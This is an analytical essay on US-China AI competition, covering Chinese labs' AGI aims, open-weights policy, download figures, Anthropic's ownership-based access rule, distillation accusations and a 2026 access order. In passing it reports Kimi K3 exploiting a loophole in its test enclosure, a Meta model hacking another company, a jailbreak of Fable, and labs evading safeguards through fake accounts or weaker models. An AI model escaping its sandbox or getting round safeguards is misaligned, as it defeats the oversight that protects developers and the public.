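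Chinese founders also have to consider their government. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, September 2026) mentions a software entrepreneur who would discuss AI risk only anonymously because the subject was sensitive. A Hoover Institution list of headlines includes a Financial Times report from July that Beijing was consulting companies about how to stop the West acquiring advanced Chinese technology and leading start-ups. President Xi Jinping headlined the World AI Conference that month, and DW reports that he said no single country should dominate AI. It is now hard to tell whether an executive who praises openness believes in it or is agreeing with the president.

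Liang's Waves interviews are therefore some of the best evidence available. He gave them before he met the premier, when he was too obscure to have much reason to flatter anyone. His leaked remarks to investors may be even more candid, if they are genuine. Fortune (2026) supports part of the leaked account, reporting that Liang promised in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open-source models while pursuing AGI.

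### Is China racing for the same prize?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, thinks the race to superintelligence is largely American. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy that puts long-term development first. In The Wire China, he writes that commissions and think tanks in Washington are calling for an AGI "Manhattan project", although China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI".

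Amadori and colleagues quote his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, in which he finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he calls it a fiction that China is racing to reach that point first and turn it into lasting dominance.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that China has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and that in public it doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. But American companies could have promoted that idea for their own reasons and still have been right about it.

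The Chinese government's main AI policy of recent years, "AI+" (as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research), fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that Xi sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries. Americans, by contrast, judge every development by whether AGI is close. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* concludes that China wants AI to become infrastructure, like electricity or water, and isn't trying to win a symbolic race. But Sheehan also says that AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most.

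Chinese companies don't fit this account as easily. Liang has said since 2023 that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has made it his company's primary objective. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot has the same goal. Moonshot's leader, Yang Zhilin, comes from the same small circle as Tang, and To Vima reports that Tang once nominated him for their university's top academic award. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously, and thinks the labs see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. Thompson finds that experts are becoming less certain that China isn't pursuing AGI.

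State funding is weaker evidence of a race than it first appears. Tan and Li write that the Chinese government has put hundreds of billions into companies like Zhipu. But in DeepSeek's funding round, the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed only 1 billion of the more than 50 billion yuan, according to Sinocism (2026). ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports that Liang put in 20 billion himself and kept full voting control. A government running a Manhattan Project would not usually accept 2 per cent of the funding and no voting control, though the Chinese government does have other ways to influence a company.

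The Low Down published part of an unconfirmed transcript of the investor meeting, in which Liang says "the government won't give me a single cent". He was explaining why DeepSeek must eventually earn money, so he was presumably thinking of subsidies and not of the fund's investment. The transcript is more useful for what it suggests about his reasons for wanting AGI. Set beside his earlier interview and Amodei's essays, it shows where the two men agree:

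| Question | Amodei | Liang |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI speed up AI research? | Yes, and it already does | Yes, and this is the fastest route to AGI |
| How much do chips matter? | They could decide whether China keeps up | They explain almost all of China's gap with America |
| Will the leader stay ahead? | Its lead may grow, because AI helps to build better AI | Others can catch up, given time and money |
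| What is AGI for? | Science and medicine, but also military strength and bargaining power | Meeting people's needs, making society more efficient and building the next generation of AI |

Liang agrees with Amodei about how AI will improve, but disagrees that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage. He told investors that DeepSeek wanted its next model, first of all, to help its own staff build the one after that. Yet he expected no company to make exceptional profits, because he thought only time and cost separated competitors. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, and Liang doesn't explain why DeepSeek wouldn't fall further behind once AI speeds up AI research.

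Liang's plans also complicate a popular contrast between Chinese and American expectations of AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden acceleration in software. In the minutes of Liang's meeting, a self-evolving "singularity" stage comes before robots, which is closer to the American expectation.

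Lin's report is the best account of how Chinese developers saw the rivalry in September 2026, soon after Amodei called for pacing. Engineers and safety specialists told her that they knew about AI's existential risks but regarded loss of control as an American problem for now, and were much more concerned with catching up. Many in China saw Amodei's proposal as self-serving. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said it looked hypocritical because he also supports the export controls that are already holding China back.

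The headline on Lin's article says that China's leading AI companies want to surpass the United States at any cost, but the people she interviewed talked about catching up. The strongest language came from China's leaders. Lin writes that they are calling for a nationwide effort on AI in Cold War terms they last used when the country wanted an atomic bomb. This is the best evidence here against Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, because it comes from the government and goes well beyond putting AI into factories.

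Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu), Huawei's rotating chairman, gave a reason other than rivalry for speeding up AI development. He suggested that Chinese AI might not yet be capable enough to pose the dangers that worry American companies. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, quotes him saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he accepted the need for balance. Huawei would sell more chips if developers sped up. His argument also holds only if the dangers are limited to the most advanced models, and Thorbecke gives two reasons to doubt that. Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its enclosure during a cybersecurity test, and a DeepSeek paper that Liang co-wrote warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

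On this evidence, several Chinese labs are racing to catch up with American ones and to build AGI, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that China isn't racing is too strong if it includes those companies. The claim is better supported for the government, whose policy has mostly been to spread AI through the economy, although its recent language counts against it. None of this evidence shows that either the companies or the government expect the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance over the United States. But labs can race without that belief, and developers who think they must catch up before they can worry about safety may take the same shortcuts as those who seek dominance.

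### How far the two rhetorics mirror each other

The two sides sound most alike when they are selling AI abroad. OpenAI accused Zhipu of trying to "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before Western companies could, while running its own programme to sell AI to foreign governments. Tsai's second basket is the same kind of offer from the Chinese side. Altman and Tsai each tell foreign buyers that relying on the other's country would be a mistake.

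The Chinese founders differ most from Amodei and Altman in what they say about the rival country. Amodei and Altman describe what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI and ask their own government to prevent it. Liang, Tang and Lin talk about who is ahead and by how much. In the statements gathered here, none of the three says that an American victory would be a catastrophe. Their main complaint is about export controls, which they treat as an obstacle to their work.

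Part of this difference comes from who speaks about geopolitics in each country. American executives make geopolitical arguments in their own names and can publicly oppose their president's policy, as Amodei did over chip sales. In China, the president and the state media speak for the nation, and a founder who joins in has little to gain and could lose a good deal by saying the wrong thing. Comparing Liang with Amodei therefore makes China look less nationalistic than it is. It would be fairer to compare Amodei's warnings about China with what Chinese political leaders say about America, and Liang's interviews with what American researchers say about their work.

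## Open weights as an American strategic asset

Liang Wenfeng described giving models away as a matter of culture. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has described it as a way for America to stay ahead of China. People who share that goal can still disagree about whether American companies should give their models away. Amodei, for example, would make developers test their most capable models before publishing them.

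### Zuckerberg's case for giving models away

On 23 July 2024, Zuckerberg published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1, then Meta's best model. He argued that keeping American models closed, as some Americans wanted, would not stop China from getting them, because the weights fit on a thumb drive, America's adversaries are good at spying, and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop them. If every model were closed, he expected a few big companies and America's rivals to have the best AI, while start-ups and universities went without.

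On this view, openness does America little harm, because it gives China only what China could steal anyway. It benefits America by making American models the world's standard, as developers everywhere build on them and make tools for them, as they did with the Linux operating system. Zuckerberg added that Meta could afford to release its models openly because it didn't make its money by selling access to them.

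In a Bloomberg interview that month, which The Express Tribune reported, Zuckerberg said that America could not reasonably aim for a lead of five or ten years but could perpetually keep one of six or eight months. Epoch AI has since measured an average lead of seven months. But if Meta releases its best model as soon as it is ready, rivals get that model the same day. Meta's lead then consists only of what it hasn't yet released, so it would have to keep producing better models faster than rivals could build on the last one.

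### Llama in two militaries

Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT from Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model from 2023 (The Japan Times, 2024). They designed it to process intelligence and provide information for operational decisions. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Meta's rules forbade military use, but Meta couldn't enforce them against people who already had the model's weights.

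Three days later Meta made an exception to those rules for the American government, as Deccan Herald reported. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, offered Llama to national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was already using it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could repair planes faster. Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg argued that a global open standard for AI would emerge "whether the United States engages or not", so America should make sure the standard was its own.

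ChatBIT shows that a foreign military can use an open American model, but it is weak evidence that Llama made the PLA stronger. The Llama model was small and a year old, and the researchers described their work in a published paper, which armies seldom allow for their most valuable tools. Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* quotes William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, who didn't see how America could keep China "out of the cookie jar" when the two countries' best AI scientists collaborate so much.

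The Llama weights Clegg offered the Pentagon gave America no military advantage, because the PLA could download them too. Any advantage had to come from what American contractors added, such as secure computers, military data and engineers who knew the work.

### How Chinese models took the lead

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, said that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had geostrategic value. It left developers to decide whether to publish their weights, and promised a supportive environment for those who did. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls. The administration thus adopted Zuckerberg's policy and part of Amodei's.

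Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads at almost the same time, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models. A week after the plan appeared, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta later prioritized models it could keep closed and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*.

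On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weights language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman said he wanted the world to build on an open AI stack created in the United States and based on democratic values. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and they judged that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

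Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for its size. The larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super exceeded their targets by about 17 to 20 times, but China's overall lead has kept growing. In the table, the figures on total downloads, model families and new adaptations come from Lambert and Brand. The count of adapted versions comes from a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, quoted by Constellation Research. The figures for newer models come from The Decoder.

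| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Downloads of the leading family, to March 2026 | Qwen (Alibaba), 942 million | Llama (Meta), 476 million |
| Share of new adaptations, February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | Llama, 11% |
| Adapted versions on Hugging Face, summer 2026 | Qwen, 151,448 | Google, 82,506 |
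| Share of 2025 downloads of models less than a year old | 44.2% | 27.9% |

China's lead comes almost entirely from Alibaba's Qwen models. Without them, the Chinese total would be about 208 million downloads, less than a third of the American total. Small models account for much of Qwen's success. In February 2026, six of them had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The American total depends almost as heavily on Llama as the Chinese total does on Qwen, so Meta's retreat in 2025 weakened the country's position.

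These numbers are rough because automated programs download the same model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. But data on actual use show a similar pattern. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, publishes figures for the ten most-used open models each month. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of that use rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. A broader count by Hugging Face (2026), which isn't limited to language models, gives China a smaller lead, with 41 per cent of the past year's downloads.

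### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Washington because it was both open and close to the frontier. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on the 27th. Between those dates, news broke that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would review whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could sanction them for it.

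American executives opposed a ban. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* that Huang called Chinese open models such as Kimi "excellent". Greg Brockman of OpenAI told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Fortune (2026) took this as opposition to the ban, though Brockman didn't quite say so.

In his first post on X, on 24 July, Huang shared a letter from 25 companies and organisations. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that American leadership will depend on AI spreading through factories, hospitals and farms, not on owning the single best model. Open weights would let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and would keep customers from depending on one supplier. The signatories admit that nobody can recall published weights and that altered copies are hard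 to trace. But they expect attackers to use advanced AI anyway, so they want defenders to have models of comparable strength. They ask Washington to widen access to computing power and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

Tom's Hardware points out that the letter doesn't mention China, although Chinese models were the ones Washington was considering banning. Some signatories have no obvious stake in American leadership. Mistral, one of the first 25, is French. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), including Lenovo, a computer maker founded in Beijing. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, had also signed by then.

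Amodei replied on the day that Moonshot released K3's weights. In his post for Anthropic, he denied that the company had ever advocated a ban, as some critics were alleging. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and gave two reasons why a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not make anyone safer:

- An authoritarian government bent on military dominance could train a model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, whatever models American businesses were using.
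- Someone planning a cyberattack or a biological attack is unlikely to be running a legitimate American business, so the ban wouldn't stop them.

Amodei asked instead for measures he already supported: tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He wrote that testing would have to be global to work, so Beijing would have to take part. He thinks it might, because an AI-assisted biological attack would threaten China as well.

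### Zuckerberg's second case for openness

The next day Zuckerberg (2026), in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the question of the age was who would have access to superintelligence. On 10 August he expanded the article into a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to hackers, businesses and governments, and concludes that safety comes from a balance of power. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss.

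Zuckerberg's argument about China has changed since 2024. He now writes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and delaying American releases by a month could lose that lead. He wants labs to give the government early versions of their models during training, so that it can fix weaknesses in critical systems without delaying the finished model. He also wants fewer restrictions on training data and distillation so that American open models can compete. OpenAI had similarly used China to argue for its position on copyright.

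Meta released a family of small open models called Muse Glimmer. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

Zuckerberg wants a balance of power among people and companies, but he also wants the United States to have an advantage over other countries. Open weights serve the first aim much better than the second, because a Chinese lab can download them as easily as an American school can. His support for chip export controls removes some of this tension, because a Chinese lab with the weights of Muse Spark would still need chips to run the model for millions of users or to train a better one. Zuckerberg agrees with Amodei on export controls and disagrees with Huang, who is his ally on open weights.

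The table sets the case that Zuckerberg and Huang's letter make for openness beside Amodei's.

| Step in the argument | Spread open models | Test models and limit chips |
|---|---|---|
| Must America lead? | Yes | Yes |
| Lead in what? | The models that the world builds on | The most powerful models |
| Can America keep its advances from China? | Not for long, because rivals steal or copy them | For long enough to matter, if it limits chips and distillation |
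| Does wide access make people safer? | Yes, because defenders gain more than attackers | Tests should decide, and in biology attackers may gain more |
| When should the government examine a model? | During training, without a fixed review | Before release, with mandatory tests |
| Should America ban Chinese open models? | No | No |

### Would China get the models anyway?

Zuckerberg was right to say in 2024 that AI companies are easy to steal from. The security ratings reported by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a determined state could steal most models. But if Chinese labs regularly had the best American weights, they probably wouldn't have stayed months behind. A spy agency might keep a stolen model to itself, so the labs' lag doesn't rule out theft.

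Even successful theft gives China less than publication does. A thief gets one version of one model, at some risk, and may have to hide it from the labs that could use it best. When a company publishes its weights, every Chinese lab gets them immediately and can build on them openly. How much more China gains from publication than from theft therefore depends on how well American companies protect their weights, and the difference would grow if they followed Amodei's advice to protect them better.

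### Does wide access help attackers or defenders?

The signatories' best evidence comes from cybersecurity. In 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the company's staff tried to analyse the attack code with closed frontier models, but safeguards blocked them. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, on their own computers. A ban on Chinese models would have removed that option. Closed labs could solve this by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, though small organisations might struggle to get approved.

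Closed models can also be dangerous. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

Amodei has the better argument on biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when everything goes well. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and that materials are easier to control than knowledge. He would change the strategy if harmful cases started to appear. That might work for a closed model, which its owner can restrict or withdraw, but an open-weights model that caused harm would already be on thousands of computers. Testing before release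 is safer, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a company can test an open model for these dangers and still publish it.

When an American open model fails the tests in Amodei's plan but people can already download an equally capable Chinese one, blocking the American model would prevent little misuse and would push its users to the Chinese model. Amodei could reply that chip controls will stop Chinese labs from reaching that level first, or that Beijing will agree to the tests. But K3 came close to the frontier despite the chip controls, and Beijing has not agreed to the tests.

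### What does a country gain when the world uses its models?

Download figures record where a model's developer has its headquarters but not where its users are, so they can't be used to tell whether Brazil or Indonesia has chosen Chinese AI over American. They can be used to test the comparison with Linux, because a standard is most valuable when people find it hard to switch away from. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements, which bring further adoption.

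Llama lost the lead it held in 2024. Meta, its developer, accounted for 44 per cent of new adaptations of open models that August and 11 per cent 18 months later. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in quality produces a large lead in adoption, because people who want an open model usually pick the best one. If so, Zuckerberg and Clegg were wrong to expect an early lead to last as it did for Linux. Qwen's lead may be just as fragile, which would make Chinese dominance less alarming than it appears from the download figures.

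A country also has less power over people who download its models than over people who rent them. The Trump administration blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, but neither Washington nor Beijing can cut off someone who has the weights. The AI Wire reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters are adaptations of Chinese ones. If Chinese labs stopped publishing, American developers could keep using the models they had and would lose only future versions.

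Spreading open models and testing them also conflict less than the argument over K3 suggested. On Hugging Face, models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads, and models with more than 100 billion for only 1 per cent. Many of the small models are search tools or similar software, which nobody could use to design a virus. America could compete for most of these users without publishing anything that would fail Amodei's tests. However, the largest models matter more than their downloads suggest, because services like OpenRouter can run one copy for thousands of customers. Small models are also improving. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from the much larger Muse Spark and designed it to run on a laptop.

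## Barred customers and Chinese-born researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic can choose who uses their closed models, and both refuse to serve China. OpenAI restricts customers based on their location, while Anthropic also considers who owns them. For 18 days in June 2026, a US government order restricted access by nationality instead, cutting off some of Anthropic's own staff.

### Where a customer is, and who owns it

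OpenAI never officially offered its products in mainland China or Hong Kong. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that people there used ChatGPT anyway, through third-party apps or software that disguised their location, and that developers sent their requests through servers abroad. In June 2024, OpenAI warned developers in China that it would block such traffic from 9 July, about two weeks before Altman's article calling for a US-led coalition. The block helped OpenAI's Chinese rivals find customers. Alibaba and Zhipu posted notices inviting the developers to switch to their models, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

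The block depends on where the user is. In *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT*, OpenAI warns that people who opened an account in a supported country may have trouble using it while visiting an unsupported one.

Anthropic also restricted access by location, but Chinese companies were getting round this by buying access through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, Anthropic barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction such as China, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such places. TRT World quotes a commentator who called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

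Anthropic gave three main reasons for turning away Chinese-owned customers, a policy it says has cost it revenue. Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence agencies, whatever its staff would prefer. A subsidiary could use Claude to build tools that end up with the Chinese military. It could also distil Claude and compete worldwide with "trusted technology companies" from America and its allies. Anthropic is one of those companies, so the last reason is partly commercial.

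### Three examples

OpenAI's block doesn't affect a Singapore company that a Chinese group owns outright, because the company's requests come from a supported country. Anthropic refuses to serve such a company, so the company's Singaporean employees lose Claude at work even if they have never been to China. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that Chinese groups were increasingly using such subsidiaries to obtain American technology.

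A London firm that is 40 per cent owned by a Chinese company is harder to classify. The stake is under the 50 per cent line, but Anthropic's test is control, and majority ownership is only one example of control. If the founders hold the other 60 per cent and the Chinese company has no special rights, the firm can use Claude. If thousands of small shareholders hold the rest and the Chinese company picks the board, Anthropic could reasonably refuse. A second Chinese company with 15 per cent would bring total Chinese ownership to 55 per cent, which is over the line.

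Ownership through a chain of companies is even harder to assess. If a Chinese group owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of a start-up, multiplying the stakes gives the group only 36 per cent of the start-up. Yet the group controls the start-up because it can decide how the holding company votes. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count such stakes. A start-up that depends on Claude therefore has a reason to turn down Chinese investment even if it would leave Chinese ownership well below the official threshold.

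A Chinese citizen who works for a British bank in London can use both companies' models, because neither rule mentions citizenship. If she moves to the London office of a Chinese-owned company, she can no longer use Claude at work. If she visits her parents in Chengdu, she may not be able to use ChatGPT while she is there.

The table applies each rule on its own, although Anthropic uses location as well as ownership.

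| Case | Location | Ownership | Nationality (the June 2026 order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group | Allowed | Barred | Only American staff allowed |
| London firm with a passive 40% Chinese investor | Allowed | Allowed | Only American staff allowed |
| Chinese citizen at a British bank in London | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| American at an American firm's Shanghai office | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
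| British engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

### The distillation accusations

Five months after Anthropic's ownership rule, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese labs of using their models despite the restrictions. OpenAI told a House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its restrictions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (2026). On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

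In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reports 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. By September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic had accused seven labs and raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges between May and July. Either the campaign had grown sharply or Anthropic had since traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

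Anthropic counted each lab's exchanges over a different period, so daily averages are a fairer comparison:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
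| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two labs obtained Claude's answers less directly. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax secretly owned a service that resold access to American models.

These totals are a better measure of unauthorised use than of how much the Chinese models learned. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and trained its Qwen models on the transcripts, which is plainly distillation. But Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own, saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but it hasn't shown how much of any particular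 Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

The evidence that the labs did it is stronger. Anthropic matched technical data from the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly warned of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", a phrase from the NSA's title for the warning. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware.

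OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### The replies from China

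China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), replied on 27 July that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and were a double standard. It claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours weakens that argument, because a lab that is already training a model can add a new American model's answers almost at once.

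The ministry had a better point about the law. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic called distillation attacks "systematic industrial espionage", but it also asked Congress to clarify that they are illegal, which suggests that the law was unclear. Using false identities and stolen credit cards to get access would be wrong whatever Congress decided about training on a model's outputs.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, accusing Anthropic of kicking away the ladder. Three months later Anthropic named SenseTime among the distillers. Fortune (2026) made a more awkward comparison, with Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Authors whose books a company took to train its model may have little sympathy when another company takes the model's answers. But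 one company's misconduct doesn't excuse another's, and the comparison doesn't affect whether distilled models are dangerous.

The ownership rule is hard to defend as fair in ByteDance's case. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic hasn't accused ByteDance of distillation, but its rule excludes ByteDance as it does Alibaba. Anthropic can answer that the Chinese state could compel either company, however well it has behaved. On that reasoning, the rule is a judgement about China's legal system, so a Chinese company can do nothing to earn an exemption.

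### What the ownership rule achieved

The rule didn't stop determined labs from using Claude. They used resellers that Anthropic calls proxy services, which open thousands of accounts under false names and replace each one that Anthropic closes. An honest subsidiary in Singapore presumably stopped using Claude when the rule took effect. Still, without the rule, a Chinese lab could have bought access openly through a foreign subsidiary.

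Anthropic's later measures depend more on behaviour. In February it tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had often used. It trained programs to recognise the patterns of distillation, and Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country such as China, Russia or Iran, it can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it.

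Some of these defences seem to have worked better than the ownership rule. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose protections they thought were weaker. A company acting alone can't stop a lab from trying its competitors' models instead.

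Anthropic's September report partly supports its fear that the Chinese state would benefit. One Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu and asked whether he was behaving abnormally. Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude. Engineers building a police database got Claude's help through DeepSeek in the same way. But both labs were sending sensitive Chinese government data to an American company, apparently without telling the customers. A lab closely directed by Beijing's security services would be unlikely to do that. The cases suggest that the companies were cutting corners to train models and serve customers, including the police and the army.

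### Eighteen days of exclusion by nationality

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It believed the government was worried about a jailbreak that let Fable find software flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws.

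According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Those controls can apply even inside the country, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner legally counts as exporting it (a *deemed export*). The firm advised companies to find out which of their foreign employees and contractors could access the models, including through other software that sends requests to Claude automatically.

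The government lifted the order on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. None of these conditions concerns nationality, which suggests the government could have pursued its aims without a nationality rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

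The order treated a British engineer in San Francisco the same as a military hacker in Shanghai, and Anthropic objected to it. But Anthropic had spent more than a year telling Washington that frontier AI was a matter of national security and that access to it should depend on a customer's ties to China. Those arguments make it harder for Anthropic to object in principle when a government restricts access more crudely, though they didn't necessarily cause the order.

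### How many researchers come from China, and how many stay

A lasting nationality rule would affect a large share of AI researchers in America. The best-known figures come from MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute, which studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It called them "top-tier" and estimated that they were roughly the top 20 per cent of the field. It judged origin by the country of a person's first degree, so the figures include people who have since become American citizens, whom a nationality rule wouldn't affect.

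| First degree of top-tier AI researchers at US institutions | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27% | 38% |
| United States | 31% | 37% |
| Elsewhere | 42% | 25% |

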